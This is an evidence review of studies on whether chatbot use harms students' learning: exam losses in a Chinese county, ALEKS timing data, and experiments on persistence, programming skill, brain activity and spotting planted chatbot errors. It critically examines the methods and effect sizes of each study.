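Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of secondary students in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied their marks for weekly homework and for monthly closed-book exams in up to nine subjects. Students did the homework on an online platform that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment. In late June 2025, the bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly Chinese tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

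The researchers used a version of difference-in-differences that allows for different starting dates. For a student who began using AI in October 2024, they took the change in her scores from September 2024 to a later month and subtracted the change over the same months among students who still hadn't used AI by June 2025. A hard exam in March, for example, lowers both groups' scores, so its effect cancels out.

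Before using AI, the students who later adopted it did almost exactly as well in exams as those who never used it, and both groups took about 64 minutes per homework assignment. The table shows what changed after the first group started using AI. Scores are percentages of the average score among students not using AI.

| Outcome | Change | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
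| Time per assignment | from 64 to 45 minutes | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6 to 10 months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

The loss in the monthly exams was small at first and grew for about six months before levelling off. Strömberg and colleagues think that students needed time to learn how to outsource their homework, and that gaps in their knowledge accumulated. In the Turkish trial, where the chatbot already had the exercises, the loss appeared within a single session.

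The entrance exams matter more to students because they determine which high school or college will admit them. Outside experts write the exams, and the graders don't know whose paper they are marking. Among all AI users who took these exams in June 2025, the average loss was only about 7%. The much larger losses in the table are for students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. This delay makes sense because the exams cover several years of material, most of which a student who took up AI in January 2025 had learned without it.

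The entrance exam results are less reliable than the monthly ones. Each student sits the entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use an earlier monthly exam as the "before" score and couldn't check whether the two groups' entrance exam results had been moving in parallel. The two-year estimates also depend on the few students who said they were already using AI by June 2023.

### How large is a 20% loss?

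Strömberg and colleagues report that the 20% loss equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD). A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to below about 92% of students. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls the effect "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. He compares it with the 0.31 SD gain found in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

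Part of the explanation is that the researchers averaged each student's marks across subjects, and averages vary less between students than marks in one subject do. A student who scores 130 in history and 70 in physics, for example, has the same average as one who scores 100 in both. The SD of the average score is about 15 points, so a fall of 20 points is 1.4 SD. In mathematics alone the SD is about 26 points, and the loss of 22 points is 0.84 SD. Most other research uses scores from one subject, so 0.84 SD is the fairer figure to compare with the trials.

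Even 0.84 SD is more than four times the loss in Turkey. The researchers misleadingly describe the two results as similar because scores fell 17% in Turkey and 20% in China. The Turkish exam was very hard, so a 17% loss was only about 5 points out of 100, and scores were widely spread. The Chinese exam was easier and most students scored close together, so a 20% loss was a much bigger setback.

The loss is also large compared with the time that students saved. According to Strömberg and colleagues, these students studied for 42 to 44 hours a week, including 35 hours in class, and AI cut their homework by 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. The researchers reply that homework is an especially useful kind of study, since it makes students recall and apply what they have been taught. They add that students who outsource their main homework may do the same with smaller assignments,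 and may then follow lessons less well. This is plausible, but a fall from the middle of the group almost to the bottom is hard to explain by homework alone, since homework took up less than a quarter of study time and even students who learned nothing from it still had 35 hours of lessons a week.

### How the researchers identify outsourcing

The researchers inferred from homework times and marks that these students were outsourcing work to chatbots, because nobody recorded what they typed. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who took longer got better marks on the homework and in exams. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. Their homework marks were very high, about what a chatbot would earn on similar questions, but their exam scores were very low.

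Strömberg and colleagues count an AI user as outsourcing if homework takes less than 50 minutes, and as outsourcing fully if it takes less than 45. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met the first definition and 50% the second. *The 50 percent problem* (Riley, 2026), an essay on the study, reports the second figure as half of all students. That is too high, because about a fifth of the students never used AI and many others had only just started.

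AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did about as well in exams as non-users who took as long. They got better homework marks, which suggests that they did use AI for it. Their exam scores before they took up AI had been close to average, so they weren't simply stronger students. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduces the time students spend learning but not how much they learn in a given time.

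This finding is disputed. Riley quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued that AI users do as well as other students or better if study time is held equal. Riley objects that holding study time equal removes the main effect of AI, which is that students stop working. Both points are reasonable because they address different questions. The overall effect depends both on whether an hour with a chatbot teaches as much as an hour without one and on how many students still put in the hour.

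The claim that AI users do better has almost no support, though. It rests on those who spent at least 75 minutes on their homework, who numbered only 20, each in a single month, according to an email from Strömberg to Riley. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, describes the roughly one in five who kept up their homework time as using AI to help rather than to offload. They may have done so because they were better at learning with AI, or because a parent was watching. Making other students spend longer on their homework might help them too if supervision was the reason, but if it was skill, they might just copy more slowly.

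### Which subjects and students lost most

Losses averaged 27% in the social sciences and 22% in mathematics and the sciences. They were smaller in English (17%) and smallest in Chinese (9%). This doesn't quite match the trials, where students lost more when they had to practise a method than when they had to learn facts and ideas. That may be because a student at Middlebury had half an hour to read about an unfamiliar topic, whereas a Chinese student could paste a geography assignment into a chatbot and do something else.

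Losses rose with use, from 5% among students who said they used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more. Boys' higher reported use accounts for most of the difference between their loss (21.6%) and girls' (18.4%). Students in lower secondary school lost more than older ones (24% compared with 17%). Teachers said that high school students had more supervised work and were more restrained in using AI.

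The strongest third of students lost 24% and the weakest third 16%. The difference is in the direction expected from the expertise reversal effect, since full solutions help stronger students less. But some of it arises because the researchers express every loss as a share of the same overall average. If scores followed a bell curve, the top third averaged roughly 111 points in September 2022 and the bottom third roughly 89. If everyone lost a fifth of their own score, the top third would lose 22 points and the bottom third 18, which is half of the observed difference.

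### Did AI cause the losses?

The students chose when to start using AI, so the result depends on the assumption that, without AI, their scores would have changed as much as those of students who never used it. That assumption could be wrong for several reasons.

Students reported their starting dates in a single survey, in some cases more than two years after they started. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each tool, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if students gave dates that were too late, their scores should already have been falling before the reported date, and they weren't. Dates that were too early would make the loss appear more gradual than it was. More troublingly, students whose marks collapsed in the autumn may have remembered that autumn as the time they started using AI, which would also produce steady scores before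 the reported date and falling scores afterwards. This is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the homework records show that homework times began to fall at the same point.

The comparison group, students who had never used AI, was a minority that became more unusual as AI spread. By June 2025, such a student might have had strict parents or no phone. The two groups had very similar earlier exam scores and were also very similar in the characteristics in the school records, such as sex, family income and parents' occupation. However, the income data look unreliable, because they put about three quarters of families below 1,000 yuan (around 140 dollars) a month in a county with an economic output of nearly 500 dollars a month per person.

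Strömberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a larger comparison group, adding students who had not yet started using AI but later did. The new estimates and standard errors for exam scores, homework scores and homework time match the old ones to two decimal places. Adding that many students should change the numbers at least slightly. The comparison group may have stayed the same by mistake, in which case the repeated analysis provides no additional evidence.

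Another possibility is that something else lowered students' scores around the time they took up AI. Demombynes gives the example of parents who move away for work, as many do in parts of China. Their children tend to do worse at school and might also turn to a chatbot for help. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if such events could cut scores by a fifth, some students who weren't using AI should have had similar falls, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. They found almost none. In 212,370 comparisons of a student's score in one month with her average six to ten months later, the score fell by 12 points or more only four times.

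That is a strong argument against coincidence as the main cause, and Demombynes accepts it. He thinks such events may still have played a minor part, which would make the true effect somewhat smaller. But the figure is also surprising, because thousands of teenagers went through illness, family trouble and loss of interest in school over those 30 months, and one would expect more than a handful to fall that far behind. Either these exams measure students with unusual consistency, or the paper doesn't explain something about the data.

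AI users could also have affected their classmates, for example if teachers made exams easier as more of the class fell behind. The researchers found no clear relation between non-users' scores and the share of AI users in their class. In county-wide exams with identical questions, AI users lost 23%, slightly more than in the exams their own teachers had set. Henkel notes that the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. That matters less for the county and entrance exams than for those written by class teachers.

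The earliest results are the hardest to believe because they imply that the weakest tools did the most damage. Strömberg and colleagues estimate the loss after five months of AI use for each month from February 2023 onwards. It fell gradually from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. But students who had used AI for five months in February 2023 must have started in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out and eleven months before Doubao did. The researchers mention that some students got round the ban on OpenAI's models, and they cite tests in which Chinese chatbots answered around 90% of school questions correctly. Those tests used later models, though, and the researchers describe the systems available in September 2022 as more limited.

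The researchers suggest that the loss shrank because students or teachers adapted. They found the same decline in the loss among students who reported starting in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI didn't cause it. But ChatGPT didn't exist in October 2022, and if those students misreported when they started, the decline may not be real. The 16% loss among students who started in January 2025 is probably a better guide to the effect of recent chatbots than the 25% loss.

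The differences between subjects raise a similar problem. Students most often reported using AI for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30% to 40% reported using it for each of the other subjects. Yet their marks fell most in politics and geography. If 40% of all students used AI for geography, they made up about half of the AI users, and they would have had to lose more than half of their marks to produce an average loss of 27% across all AI users by themselves. Students may have used AI in more subjects than they reported, or they may have paid less attention at school in general. The cause of such a general loss of attention could be AI or something that came with it, such as a new phone.

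AI probably lowered these students' scores, since scores were similar beforehand, homework and exams changed at the same time, and heavier users lost more. The size of the effect is far less certain than the narrow margins of error suggest. Account records from the AI companies would show when students started using AI much more reliably than the students' memories do.

### Problems that students can and can't paste

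*Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares types of problem instead of AI users with non-users, so it doesn't depend on students' memories. Its records come from ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth, Sina Rismanchian, is a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who has interned at the company.

 

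Some ALEKS problems are word problems, like the one about cinema tickets, which a student can copy into a chatbot in seconds. Others require her to read a graph and then draw or move something on the screen. A chatbot helps much less with these, because she still has to enter the answer herself. If students began outsourcing their work after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the time they spend on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems. Anything that affects both types equally, such as weaker students or a faster website, cancels out in this comparison.

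The researchers tested this on 3.2 million records of students practising between 2015 and 2025, from grade 5 to college algebra. In words, their equation is:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem × quarters since ChatGPT) + error

In symbols, for topic *j* in quarter *q*:

Y(j, q) = δ(j) + τ(q) + β × W(j) × T(q) + u(j, q)

The topic effect δ accounts for some topics taking longer than others, and the quarter effect τ accounts for speedups or slowdowns shared by all topics. W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. T is 0 before ChatGPT's release and then rises by 1 each quarter. The model uses the logarithm of time, so β measures a proportional change, and a negative β means time on word problems is falling relative to time on graph problems.

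After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, compared with graph problems, fell by 2.8% per quarter (β = −0.0284). Over eleven quarters, the total fall was 26.9%, which would shorten a four-minute problem to just under three minutes. The fall was 31.3% for high school students and 9% for middle school students, and there was no detectable change in grade 5. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems. Adjusting for that trend increases the falls to about 36% in college and 37% in high school.

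According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the researchers think that some students pull the average down by spending only seconds on a word problem, so not every student necessarily sped up. Very short times strongly affect an average of logarithms. If college students pasted one word problem in eight into a chatbot and took 20 seconds over it instead of four minutes, that alone would produce the whole fall in the college average.

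### What happened under supervision

More than 400 American colleges use a test from the same platform to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. The researchers applied the same equation to 12.2 million response times from this test. At home, students' times on word problems fell by 11.6% compared with graph problems. Under supervision, the estimated change was zero, with a plausible range from 3% faster to 3% slower. So the drop at home wasn't just the result of students becoming quicker at word problems.

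The researchers measured learning by whether students answered correctly when they retook the test after a chance to practise on the platform. The software normally chooses questions based on how well a student is doing, which would distort the comparison, so they used only the one question in 30 that it picks independently of the student's earlier answers. This left 6,698 answers given under supervision between 2020 and 2025.

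The equation is the same except that the outcome is now the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and β was −0.0260 per quarter. Over eleven quarters, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% compared with graph problems. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% fall in the odds means a smaller fall in the success rate. If students used to get 70% of these problems right, their odds were 70 to 30, or 2.33. A 25% fall makes the odds 1.75, which is a success rate of 1.75 ÷ 2.75, or about 64%.

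FutureEd reports a drop from about 80% to about 60% correct and describes it as a fall of roughly 25% in the odds, but going from 80% to 60% cuts the odds from 4 to 1.5, a fall of more than 60%. A 25% fall in the odds would lower a success rate of 80% to 75%.

The 25% fall in the odds is equivalent to about 0.16 SD under a common conversion, close to the 0.19 SD loss in Turkey. But the estimate is much less certain than the one for study time. The plausible range is a 2% to 44% fall in the odds. A 70% success rate would drop to just under 70% at the low end and to 57% at the high end. When the researchers assumed a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline, the estimated fall was 18% and was not quite statistically significant. In another check, they randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times. The shuffled labels produced an effect at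 least as large as the original estimate 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when labels were shuffled only among problems of similar difficulty.

On the test at home, students' odds of getting word problems right rose by 85% compared with graph problems. The researchers argue that only AI can explain why results improved at home and worsened under supervision. The rise at home is good evidence that students used chatbots during the test. But it doesn't show much about why supervised students did worse, because the two changes could have different causes. For example, students who missed part of school in the pandemic might have become weaker readers, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. Supervised results on the two kinds of problems moved in parallel before ChatGPT, which counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

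The researchers did not observe whether any individual student used AI. The practice records and placement tests come from different groups of students, so the data can't show that the students who rushed through their practice were the ones who later got the answers wrong. Shorter practice times also don't prove that students learned less, since a student might finish sooner because a chatbot had explained the method to her.

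The comparison will also become harder as AI models get better at reading graphs and operating web pages for users. If students start having AI solve graph problems too, times on both types of problem will fall together, and this method will show no effect even if students are learning less.

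## Which abilities suffer: skill, understanding, persistence or self-assessment?

The evidence of harm is strongest for the skill that people were practising with the chatbot. In one small experiment, programmers who used AI to work with a new tool also understood it less well. The evidence that chatbots make people give up sooner is weaker, and the evidence on whether users overestimate what they have learned is mixed. These losses most likely occur because people think less about the problems and, at home, also spend less time on them.

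### Skipped problems and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also tested persistence in three experiments, including the fraction experiment, with 1,222 participants in total. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay was fixed and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treat a skipped problem as a sign that someone didn't want to try.

In the first experiment, 354 people got 12 practice problems, from simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to calculations with three steps. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. The second experiment, with 667 people, was almost the same but began with a short pretest. In the third, 201 people answered multiple-choice reading questions. For each question, they read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how the second author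 would respond to the first. They answered five questions with or without the chatbot, then three more on their own.

The table shows the results for the final three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, had AI before | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
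| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row exaggerates the loss because of the exclusion rule described earlier. In the second experiment, which corrected this flaw, the chatbot group still solved fewer problems, but chance could easily explain the difference in skipping. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the group without AI scored 85% and the group with AI scored 78%, so the loss wasn't limited to people who were bad at fractions.

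The evidence for lower persistence therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

Giving up explains at most about half of the drop in scores. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for 9 of the 17 points lost in the first experiment, 3 of the 6 in the second and 7 of the 13 in reading. The real share is probably smaller, since people tend to skip problems they find hard. The rest of the loss came from wrong answers.

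In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% of those who had asked for hints and 7% of the group without AI. Their solve rate fell 11 points from the pretest, while the hint group's rose 5 points and the rate of the group without AI hardly changed. The drop from their own pretest makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were simply worse at fractions. But they chose to ask for answers and may have cared less about the task, in which case they would probably have skipped more problems even without a chatbot.

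The instructions could also have widened the gap. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues urged the group without AI to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the chatbot group to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. In the reading experiment, the group without AI had a panel of tips during practice, so that both groups would lose something from the screen when the test began. But losing a list of tips is less annoying than losing a chatbot that has been answering the questions, and some people may have skipped questions out of irritation that would pass in a few minutes. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

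The people without AI probably got back into practice with fractions, while those who copied answers didn't. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had even appeared in the practice set. Forgetting is a much less likely explanation, because these adults had learned fractions at school and spent only a quarter of an hour with the chatbot.

### Understanding a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to work with Trio, an add-on library for Python that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints a line every second while other parts of the program keep running. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete,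 correct code for both tasks.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The programmers who had used AI averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for the others, a difference of 0.74 SD. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either figure is much larger than the 6 points lost in the second fraction experiment or the 5 points lost in Turkey. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on the tasks, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

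The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI got better at debugging because they had to do more of it. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Programmers learned something specific about Trio by fixing some of these errors. For example, Python gives a warning if a programmer starts a function but forgets to make the program wait for it, and fixing that requires understanding how Trio schedules tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question, and each type had only a few questions.

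The MIT students who copied their physics homework fell behind on calculation but not on concepts, whereas these programmers did worse on concepts too. This may be because the physics students could also learn the concepts in class, while the programmers had only the tasks and whatever they read while doing them.

The participants weren't students, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They got a flat fee of 150 dollars and instructions to finish as quickly as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than a student has to learn for an exam. However, the researchers took unusual care to keep AI out of the comparison group. In their first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of those told to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

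They also used the recordings to sort the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
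| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%, slightly above the 67% for the group without AI. But the 69% comes from the higher-scoring half of the AI group, while the 67% includes the weak and uninterested members of the other group, so the comparison can't show that AI doesn't harm learning when people use it to understand. People who ask about concepts may be the ones who would have learned most anyway. The people who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they were lost, which would also explain why they took longest and scored lowest.

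The two people in the last row took a full solution, as the four in the first row did, and then questioned the assistant about it. That is close to the self-explanation that helps students learn from worked examples. Two people are far too few to show that it works, but a researcher could easily test it by telling randomly chosen students to do the same.

### "Metacognitive laziness"

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that a paragraph made no sense and deciding to reread it. In an early experiment, *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that chatbots reduce it. In summer 2023, 117 university students read texts in English, their second language, and wrote an essay about education in 2035. After two hours, they had one more hour to revise with GPT-4, a human writing expert to chat with, a set of automatic checking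 tools or no extra help, assigned at random.

The students with GPT-4 improved their essays most, by about two points more than each of the other groups. But within a day, all four groups did about equally well on a test of what they had learned and on a test of applying it to a new field. The students with GPT-4 also reported as much effort, interest and confidence in their ability as the others.

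Fan and colleagues claim that students who revised their essays with GPT-4 showed "metacognitive laziness", meaning that they left the planning and checking of their work to the AI. They base this on records of clicks and keystrokes. During the revision, these students mostly went back and forth between the chatbot and their essay, while students without help more often went back to the reading and the instructions. Students who had help from a human expert also connected their revisions to the reading more than the GPT-4 group did.

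The term "metacognitive laziness" overstates the evidence. Students with GPT-4 opened the instructions and marking criteria more often than students without help, and the two groups planned and monitored their work about equally often. They differed in the order of their actions, and some of that difference was inevitable because only one group had a chatbot to return to. The researchers admit that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness. One of them, Dragan Gašević, has since helped develop a questionnaire for it, which AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* describes.

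The equal test scores don't show that the students lost anything by relying on GPT-4, but with only 25 to 35 students in each group, they don't rule out a modest loss. The experiment also provides little evidence about full solutions. Every student had written a complete draft before getting any help, and the researchers had told the chatbot to give advice and not to write the essay, although some students still copied sentences from it.

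### Less effort and fewer reasons

*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), another early experiment, found lower effort and weaker reasoning among students who used ChatGPT than among those who used Google. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 91 students at a German university to advise a friend on whether sunscreen with nanoparticles is safe. They randomly assigned the students to research the question with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or Google for exactly 20 minutes. The students then rated how demanding the research had been and wrote their advice without notes.

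Students who had used ChatGPT and students who had used Google gave similar advice, but the ChatGPT group gave fewer reasons for it. The ChatGPT group mentioned an average of 1.20 of the seven relevant points on the researchers' list, compared with 1.87 for the Google group, a difference of about 0.7 SD. One of these points was that sprays are riskier because people can inhale the particles. The ChatGPT group also rated the research as less demanding in every respect. The largest difference was in germane load, the effort of making sense of the material, which they rated 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the Google group.

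Lower effort was associated with a little less than half of the difference in reasoning that Stadler and colleagues found, and the estimate for the rest was too imprecise to be statistically significant. These estimates don't support their conclusion that lower effort fully explains the weaker reasoning. The students also rated their own effort, and the paper's example question for germane load, which asks whether it was difficult to connect the main points, measures difficulty as much as effort.

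A simpler explanation is that the two groups read different things. A student who opens five websites about sunscreen probably finds more of the seven points than one who reads a few replies from GPT-3.5. If ChatGPT's replies left out sprays, even a diligent student would have left them out of the advice. Current chatbots search the web and write much fuller answers, so the difference might be smaller today.

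### Brain activity during essay writing

The most widely discussed study of mental effort is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), carried out at MIT. The researchers used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people, mostly students at Boston-area universities. Over four months, each person wrote three 20-minute essays in separate sessions, on questions such as whether having too many choices is a problem. One group of 18 used only GPT-4o, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools.

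The researchers measured brain connectivity, or how closely signals at different electrodes were related. Connectivity was generally strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used GPT-4o. After each session, the researchers asked people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. In the first session, 83% of the GPT-4o group couldn't, according to Slashdot's *MIT Experiment Finds ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Weakens Student Brain Connectivity and Memory*. People in that group were also least likely to feel that the essay was their own.

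Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the former GPT-4o users wrote without it and those who had written without tools used it. The former GPT-4o users showed lower brain connectivity than the group without tools had reached by its third session. Kosmyna and colleagues see this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a lasting harm from having relied on AI.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise several objections:

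- The sample was too small. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how they corrected for the number of tests. With that many, dozens would come out significant by chance.
- The study counts connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of these doesn't necessarily have a less active brain.
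- People who used a search engine could quote from their essays as well as people without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that each step towards outside help adds to the debt.

Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

The comparison behind "cognitive debt" is also flawed because the former GPT-4o users were writing without tools for the first time in the study in the fourth session, while the people they fell short of had already done so twice. It would be fairer to compare them with the no-tools group in its first session, and the former GPT-4o users had higher connectivity than that. This gives no sign of lasting harm, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o helped them either, because they were also writing about a topic they had chosen before.

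It is also unsurprising that people can't quote sentences they didn't write. The finding shows that many participants outsourced the essay, but it doesn't show what they would have learned by writing it themselves. Nobody tested their knowledge or had them write an essay on a new topic without AI. Stanković and colleagues also point out that understanding an argument matters more than reciting a line from it. The study is therefore weak evidence about learning, even though its pictures of brain activity are striking.

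### Why do scores fall?

Students may learn less with a chatbot because they practise for less time, think less while practising, come to expect quick answers, or wrongly believe they have understood. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

Lost time clearly matters in ordinary homework, but it doesn't fully explain why people learn less with AI. College students now spend about a quarter less time on the ALEKS problems that they can paste into a chatbot, and in Barcaui's trial, adjusting for study time removed about 40% of the gap in test scores. But the programmers with AI did much worse on the quiz than those without it, even though both groups took about the same time.

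The total does not show that the programmers with AI worked differently. They spent less of their time coding, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. One could call this less practice or less effort per minute, but the amount of thinking people did themselves seems to be what matters. Some programmers retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, which took longer, but they scored no better on the quiz. They had practised typing the code, but the assistant had still decided what to write. These groups were small and people were not assigned to them, so this is only weak evidence.

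The sunscreen experiment also fits this explanation, because both groups had 20 minutes. But Stadler and colleagues note that the ChatGPT users may have finished early and waited, in which case they spent less time on the task. The Middlebury students who had AI also worked as long as the others but learned more, probably because AI saved them time on writing and they spent some of it reading. Students can therefore learn either more or less with a chatbot than without one in the same amount of time.

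The results from the Chinese county suggest that AI use at home does harm mostly by reducing the time students spend on homework, since AI users who kept up their homework time did about as well in exams as non-users. But only a minority of users kept up their time, and they may not have been typical.

Liu and colleagues favour changed expectations as the explanation for lower persistence. Someone who gets every answer in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder than before and the chatbot becomes more tempting each time. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved. They measured neither expectations nor confidence, so both ideas remain untested.

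Their reading experiment offers some indirect support. Five practice questions are unlikely to make an adult a better reader, so missed practice is a poor explanation for a 13-point loss. Being less willing to make an effort is a better explanation, and it could also lead to wrong answers if people read the texts less carefully. But all the questions described in the paper had much the same form, so people who worked through the first five with a panel of tips may simply have learned how to handle them.

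The evidence is mixed on whether AI gives students a false sense of understanding. The Turkish students who scored lower after using GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others. But the programmers who used AI said they had learned less than the others did, and they were right. Some wrote that they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. People in both studies gave these ratings after the test, so seeing the questions can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the Turkish students lost only about 5 points out of 100, which is harder to notice than the programmers' 17. Experienced programmers have also learned many libraries before and know how it feels to understand one.

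Even where students in these experiments overestimated their understanding, this can't have lowered their scores much, because they took the test straight after a fixed practice session and had no chance to act on their overconfidence. At home, a student may stop studying because the solution seemed clear. This reduces her learning by shortening her study time, so an analysis that adjusts for study time would miss the effect.

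Researchers could separate these explanations better by having people practise fractions with a chatbot and then testing them on reading. Missed practice with fractions can't make anyone worse at reading, so a lower score would point to changed expectations or to annoyance at losing the chatbot. Testing some participants a day later would help tell those two apart, since the annoyance should have passed by then. Researchers could measure false understanding by asking people to predict their scores before the test and letting half of them choose when to stop practising.

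## How often do students notice a wrong AI answer, and what does a missed error cost?

People learning a new topic from a chatbot seem to miss most of its errors. In the most realistic experiment so far, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. People whose chatbot made errors got fewer than half as many practice problems right as people whose chatbot made none. Engineering students did far better when researchers asked them to judge solutions in a subject they had already studied. Chatbots make far fewer errors than they did in 2023, but the remaining errors are more often on hard questions, where students rarely correct them.

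### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 177 college students and adult learners. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. Participants worked through practice problems on a site that resembled an online course and could ask the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

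The learners also had an online textbook and a search engine to check the chatbot's answers. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

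A student doing homework has no report button and no bonus, so she would probably catch even fewer errors of this kind. However, the reports may undercount the errors people noticed, since some may have doubted a reply and looked the matter up without pressing the button. There can't have been many such people, because practice scores fell by about 35 points.

These scores measure assisted performance, so part of the fall may simply reflect people using wrong replies to answer the problems. But Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered self-efficacy, or people's belief in their own ability. A learner who follows a wrong explanation and then gets the problems wrong may well blame herself. The study was quasi-experimental, so people weren't assigned to groups purely at random and the groups may have differed in other ways, though only a very large difference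 would produce a 35-point gap.

Surveys and interviews gave some reasons for the missed errors. Some people checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner knows little that a wrong reply could contradict, and the reply may confirm a misconception she already has. Others assumed that the chatbot knew more than they did, especially on new topics, because it sounded fluent and confident. People who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. Li, Song and colleagues later added, in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), that learners may have too much to think about at once or may care more about finishing the task.

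Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience reported fewer of the chatbot's errors. Practice scores fell more for women and people who knew less statistics when they encountered errors. These comparisons divide 177 people into small groups, so they are less certain than the overall result.

### Early experiments with GPT-3.5

Two 2023 experiments are often cited as evidence that students can't recognise wrong answers. Both used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

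In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave university students with a background in physics 30 minutes to work on four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for high school students. 27 of the students could use ChatGPT and 12 could use Google. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve if a student pasted them in, although it could help with parts of them. Even so, copying and pasting accounted for 42% of the students' requests to ChatGPT, compared with 4% of their Google searches.

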